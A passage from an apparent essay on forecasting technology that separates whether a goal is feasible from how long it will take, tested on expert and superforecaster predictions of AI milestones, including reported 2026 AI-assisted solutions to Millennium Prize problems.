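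The method addresses the weakness in the wind and nuclear forecasts, where technical experts missed the effects of auctions and regulation. Its test so far is modest. Gambhir and colleagues describe an experiment in which Savage's team asked 133 people about electric and self-driving vehicles, and told some of them to consider policy, economic and social factors. Those people gave wider ranges for the future and were less overconfident about present-day values, which the researchers could check.

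The experiment tested only the prompting, not the full exchange between experts. Wider ranges are an improvement only if the old ones were too narrow, and nobody can yet check the forecasts of the future. Still, overconfidence is the most consistent fault in energy elicitations, so an easy way to reduce it is worth having. As in a Delphi survey, agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than agreement before it, so it is sensible to record each group's first forecast before the exchange begins.

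### Questions to put to an expert

A forecaster who asks "When will it happen?" gets one number that mixes physics, money, politics and hope. These questions help to take it apart:

1. **What would count as success?** A first demonstration, a licensed product and wide use can be decades apart.
2. **How likely is it that anyone ever succeeds, and what would stop them?** The number is the expert's p. The reason shows whether "never" stands for a law of nature or a lack of money.
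3. **If a full budget arrived tomorrow, by what year would you be 10%, 50% and 90% sure of success?** This gives the length of the work without the wait for approval.
4. **With funding as it really is, how likely is success within 10, 25 and 50 years?** Asking for some answers as years and others as probabilities helps to expose the wording effects that Grace and colleagues found. If the answers don't fit together, the expert can reconcile them.
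5. **Which steps remain, and which have to wait for others?** The steps that must follow one another set the earliest date.
6. **How long did the last comparable step take, and how could this one take as long?** Buehler's students became less optimistic only when they had to connect the past with the present plan.
7. **Who decides on the money, the licence and the first orders?** If the expert doesn't know, the forecaster should ask someone else about that part of the wait.
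8. **What date would you have given five years ago?** A date that has slipped by five years in five years is a warning.
9. **What should happen in the next two years if you are right, and what if the goal is 30 years away?** The answer tells the forecaster in advance which news should change the forecast.

The engineers who gave 50% might say, in answer to the third and fourth questions, that they had assumed a fully funded programme starting now. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of such a programme and almost no chance of success within ten years without one. Their 50% then implies a ten-year probability of 0.4 × 50%, or 20%, which is close to the 22.5% from the split and suggests that the two sides had been disagreeing about the budget.

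## Forecasts of AI milestones since 2022 as a test

Old forecasts are often hard to audit because their wording is vague and they lack probabilities. In two projects since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute has largely avoided both problems by asking domain experts and superforecasters for probabilities and publishing the rules for judging each question in advance. Many of the questions are about AI, and AI researchers reached some of the milestones much earlier than most participants expected. These forecasts are therefore a good test of whether splitting a forecast into p and G(t) helps show where it went wrong.

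### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical participant failed to beat two simple formulas, one that projected no change and one that extended the current trend. The organisers put this down partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical participant's, though still no better than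 extending the trend.

The similar overall scores conceal a clear difference on AI. These are the probabilities each group gave to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
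| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

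So the experts were the more optimistic group in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Moving every expert's date later by the same amount would have improved the climate forecasts and made the AI forecasts worse. One likely reason is that a new AI model can raise a test score as soon as it is ready, whereas a hydrogen plant needs a site, a builder and customers.

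The four outcomes are probably only modest evidence that the experts understood AI better than the superforecasters did. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. The combined ratio should therefore probably be not much more than 3, the average for a single outcome.

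The scores also don't show whose long-range forecasts to trust, because the organisers found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the near-term questions and their views on risks up to 2100. A better test will come in 2030, when the organisers find out whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

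### A question about the hardest problems in mathematics

The institute's second project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which has questioned the same people every month since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts recruited from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. LEAP links the experts' pay to their accuracy, which few earlier surveys did.

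In August and September 2025 the panel forecast AI's progress on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. The 277 experts who took part estimated how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" another by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Their median answers were 10%, 20% and 60%, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

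The 58 superforecasters' median for 2030 was 20.5%, almost the same as the experts' 20.4%, and LEAP reports that the two groups gave similar forecasts for the other dates too. The experts differed far more among themselves. A quarter of them gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the top quarter gave above 81% and the bottom quarter below 30%.

The experts and superforecasters with low forecasts often relied on a base rate. People had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, which implies about a 4% chance a year that someone would solve at least one of the remaining six. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, thought that was too high because the problems are much older than the prize. If each had been open for about a century, the chance would be below 1% a year.

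Both base rates came from people working without much help from AI. Their failures would have been just as likely whether or not AI was about to succeed, so a forecaster could properly discount them and start counting afresh. Respondents with high forecasts either ignored the base rates or argued that AI had made them irrelevant. They pointed to the Olympiad result and to computers' ability to check mathematical work. One sceptic, a mathematician, replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. Other sceptics thought that AI would need an entirely new design.

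The two sides also quoted different authorities. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within 12 to 18 months. In June the Clay institute's president said AI was still "very far away" from saying anything serious about them.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland says Hassabis's statement influenced his forecast more than anything else. He considered whether it was hype or whether Hassabis knew something, and settled on 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Hassabis had an obvious interest in making the claim, but he also had evidence about unpublished work that almost nobody else had seen. Given both, Mayland's 40%, twice the panel's median, seems fair.

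### Two solutions in 2026

Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The announcement came a year after the survey and about two months after the end of the period Hassabis had given. Press reports had named Navier–Stokes as the problem he probably meant, but the solution came from a rival of his company.

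Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude", the company's AI model (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). He released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines long and that a group of independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

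In 2014 Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh had used this hypothesis as their example of a problem for which nobody could predict when a solution would come. Twelve years later the forecasts were still poor. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that a proof might come in 2050 with help from AI. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for a proof had been December 2059.

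There was also little warning. In August Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to work on the hypothesis. The model failed to resolve it but produced a new result about prime numbers. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. That was a fair reading of the evidence, but it gave little indication of what would happen in the next three months.

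By the autumn, superforecasters had raised their forecasts considerably. Williams reports that they gave a 10% chance that someone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. At most 16 weeks remained after the Navier–Stokes announcement, so 10% was equivalent to at least 29% a year, several times the rate implied by the panel's answers in 2025. They still thought this unlikely, but someone did solve another problem before the year ended.

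### How the questions resolve

The panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute says so, so a proof alone does not settle it. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Five specialists must also agree that the AI-assisted part of the solution is original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI.

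The Metaculus questions use different rules. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024) requires the AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the result. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI*, by the Metaculus user isinlor (2020), is instead about whichever problem is solved next.

| Question | Forecast before the solutions | Position in December 2026 |
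|---|---|---|
| LEAP: AI solves or assists, by 2027 | 10% | Heading for "no", since a solution had to be in print by the end of 2025 |
| LEAP: the same, by 2030 | 20% | Open; needs publication by the end of 2028 |
| LEAP: the same, by 2040 | 60% | Open; "yes" looks very likely |
| Metaculus: AI alone, with a journal paper | Median December 2035 | Open |
| Metaculus: AI solves the next problem | 38% | Navier–Stokes points to "yes", depending on what counts as "by AI" |

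The panel's 2027 question will therefore probably resolve as "no", although AI helped to solve two of the problems in 2026. Mayland had read the institute's rules and gave that date only a 2% chance. Experts who gave it 10% will score worse than he does, even though they judged more accurately what AI could do by then.

The 2030 question could still resolve as "no". The Clay institute took more than seven years after publication to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture. If it takes as long this time, a paper printed in 2027 would not win recognition until 2034. The Riemann proof has not yet been published as a paper. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it a "travesty of slop". Mathematicians may accept a computer-checked proof faster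 than they accepted the Poincaré papers, but they still need a version that can be published.

The Riemann proof fits "assist" better than "operating independently". MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The condition that people could not have managed without AI may also be hard to meet. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Other mathematicians are still checking it. If it holds up, the five specialists will have to consider whether Claude's part was indispensable.

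To learn from these questions, a forecaster has to distinguish the proof from its recognition, because the panel was asked about recognition while most people who cite the forecast care about the proof.

### Where the error lay

If the panel's medians were one person's forecast, the 60% for success by 2040 would mean that p, the probability that AI ever succeeds, was at least 0.6. Becoming certain of eventual success could then have multiplied the probability for each date by at most 1/0.6, or 1.67. The 20% for 2030 would have risen to no more than 33%.

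The larger error was therefore in the waiting time, G(t). If the forecaster was already certain of eventual success and assumed a constant hazard rate, the medians imply a chance of about 4 to 7% a year, depending on whether the forecaster allowed for the two-year wait. OpenAI announced its solution within the first year. Giving even odds to a solution in that time would have required a rate roughly ten times as high. Arguments that AI could eventually succeed could not have made up the difference, because the calculation already assumes the forecaster was certain of that.

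This doesn't apply to a minority of the experts, whose views don't show in the medians. One expert in ten gave no more than 10% for 2040, so their p may have been anywhere from 0.1 upwards. Some respondents argued that language models were fundamentally incapable of the creativity required. Their error may well have been about feasibility, at least with the methods of 2025, and an expert who changed their mind about that could have raised their forecasts several-fold.

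Even among the sceptics, though, the two errors can be hard to tell apart. Someone who says that AI needs an "entirely new" design may mean that AI will never succeed, or only that it won't succeed until that design exists. LEAP asked for probabilities at three dates, and we can't tell from the answers which of these views a respondent held. A separate question about whether AI would *ever* help to solve such a problem would have made this clear.

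### How much one surprise proves

A single success is weak evidence that a 20% forecast was wrong. Suppose that before the solutions appeared, a reader saw an 80% chance that the right forecast for 2030 was 20% and a 20% chance that it was 60%. A success is three times as probable if the right forecast was 60%. If we count the announcements as a success and ignore the wait for recognition, the reader should now be 57% sure that the panel's 20% was right.

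The early date adds little evidence. If the two-year wait is included and the hazard rate is constant, a 20% forecast for 2030 implies a chance of about 6.5% in the first year, and a 60% forecast implies about 24%. The ratio between the two chances rises from 3 to 3.7, so the reader should be 52% sure of the panel's figure. The second solution adds less evidence than the first, because whatever made AI good enough to solve one problem probably helped with the other.

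People also discuss the mathematics forecast because its outcome was spectacular. The panel has made forecasts about electricity, drug sales, driverless taxis and much else, and most of those questions are still open. Judging the panel on the mathematics forecast alone would mean choosing a famous case, as Ord did with Rutherford. The climate questions in the 2022 tournament show that forecasters' errors can just as easily go the other way.

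Still, the repeated errors about AI are better evidence than any one of them. The tournament's participants underestimated AI's test scores, and three years later the panel made a similar mistake about harder mathematics. Forecasts from the spring of 2026 may also prove too low. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks, in hours of an expert's work, that models can complete 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey opened on 20 April. In the survey, which closed on 11 May, the median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, with more than seven months of the year left.

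These cases give a forecaster reason to shorten the expected waits for AI goals that depend on software and have clear tests of success. They provide much less evidence about other goals.

### Asking for feasibility and timing separately

The spring survey also came close to asking for p and G(t) directly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP first asked for the probability that most of its panellists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. It then asked in which year this would happen if it happened at all. Under the survey's demanding definition, a system on the market must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of their labour.

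The median expert gave 80% for the first part and 2050 for the second. Multiplying the two parts gives a rough forecast for each date:

| Year | Probability if it happens before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The product of two medians isn't exactly the median of everyone's own products, but it should be close enough here. According to the institute's summary, most experts expect general intelligence before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050. The answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050, though readers could easily take the summary to mean 50%. The overall forecast reaches 50% in about 2057.

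Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that general intelligence would arrive before 2100, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047. Proof that it would arrive before 2100 could raise the experts' probability of arrival by 2039 only from 20% to 25%, so anyone who puts that probability at 60% disagrees with them about when it will arrive.

A survey of digital minds separates the question even further. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, define these as computer systems capable of subjective experience, and asked about those whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly that of a typical human. In February and March 2025 they questioned 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters. The median probability that digital minds are possible in principle was 90%. The median probability that anyone will ever create them was 73%. Participants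 then gave probabilities by date:

| Created by | Median probability | Share of the 73% |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% | 6% |
| 2030 | 20% | 27% |
| 2040 | 40% | 55% |
| 2050 | 50% | 68% |
| 2100 | 65% | 89% |

The last column is an estimate of G(t). The first two answers imply that, of the 27% chance that nobody ever creates a digital mind, 10 percentage points come from the chance that digital minds are impossible. The other 17 come from the chance that they are possible but people never create them, perhaps because of regulation or because a catastrophe comes first.

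If a philosopher now proved that digital minds are possible, the probability that people create them would rise from 73% to 0.73/0.90, or 81%. The probability for 2030 would rise from 20% to about 22% if the proof had no bearing on speed. Even such a large philosophical result would have almost no effect on the forecast, because the participants were already fairly sure that digital minds are possible.

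The figures deserve caution, partly because Caviola and Saad recruited mainly through research groups and networks that already took the subject seriously. They warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. Comparing the two surveys suggests that this affected the forecasts. The digital-minds participants gave a 40% chance of digital minds by 2040, twice the probability that the LEAP experts' answers imply for general intelligence by 2039. Yet 89% of them thought that digital minds were unlikely to arrive before general intelligence, so they must have expected general intelligence much sooner than the LEAP panel did. It is also hard to see how anyone could score these forecasts, because there is no agreed test for subjective experience.

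### What the mathematics results imply for other work

Faster progress in mathematics has led some people to shorten their forecasts for AI in general. On 13 November 2026, a week before the Riemann announcement, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, and gives the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason.

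Ege Erdil, who wrote the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule with Sevilla, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

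Part of the gap arises because the forecasts have different goals. Full automation sounds like a higher bar than matching experts, and the 2016 survey of AI researchers showed how far such a change in wording can move a date. Disagreement about feasibility explains very little of the gap, since a median of 2040 requires a p of at least 0.5 and Erdil takes even the fastest outcome seriously. The dispute is about a later step in the argument, the inference that AI will advance as quickly elsewhere as it did in mathematics.

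Williams gives arguments for and against that step. The skills behind the Riemann proof resemble the mathematical work of improving AI models, so the proof may foreshadow faster progress in AI research and then in other fields. But those skills may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, in which case AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky takes the first view and calls the Riemann hypothesis the result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI.

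The mathematics results are strong evidence of fast progress in other fields only if they would have been unlikely without it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a fast path, on which gains in mathematics carry over to most other work, and 80% to a slow path, on which each field progresses at its own pace. If the results were four times as probable on the fast path as on the slow one, the probability of the fast path rises to 50%. If they were only 1.2 times as probable, it rises to 23%. Two forecasters who agree about everything that happened in 2026 can therefore arrive at very different dates.

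A good argument supports the lower ratio. A program like Lean can check an AI's proof at once, so AI might have advanced quickly in mathematics even if it was going to be slow everywhere else. Most work lacks such a check, and some of it can't be sped up much. Even if an AI designs a fusion reactor, people still have to build it and run it for years to learn whether it lasts. The argument is weaker for AI research, where much of the work is writing code and running experiments on computers, so Patel's forecast for AI researchers is easier to defend than the one for every field by 2030.

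The next two years will help show which of the two views is more accurate. If Erdil's two figures are treated as points on one forecast, which is only roughly right, the hazard rate is about 10% a year until the end of 2028 and about 4% after that. If 2028 ends without AI that surpasses every human expert, the chance of such AI by 2040 falls from 50% to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, and Erdil's median should move later. Patel's forecast would need a larger revision, because the first expected milestone, AI that matches the best AI researchers, should have arrived by then.
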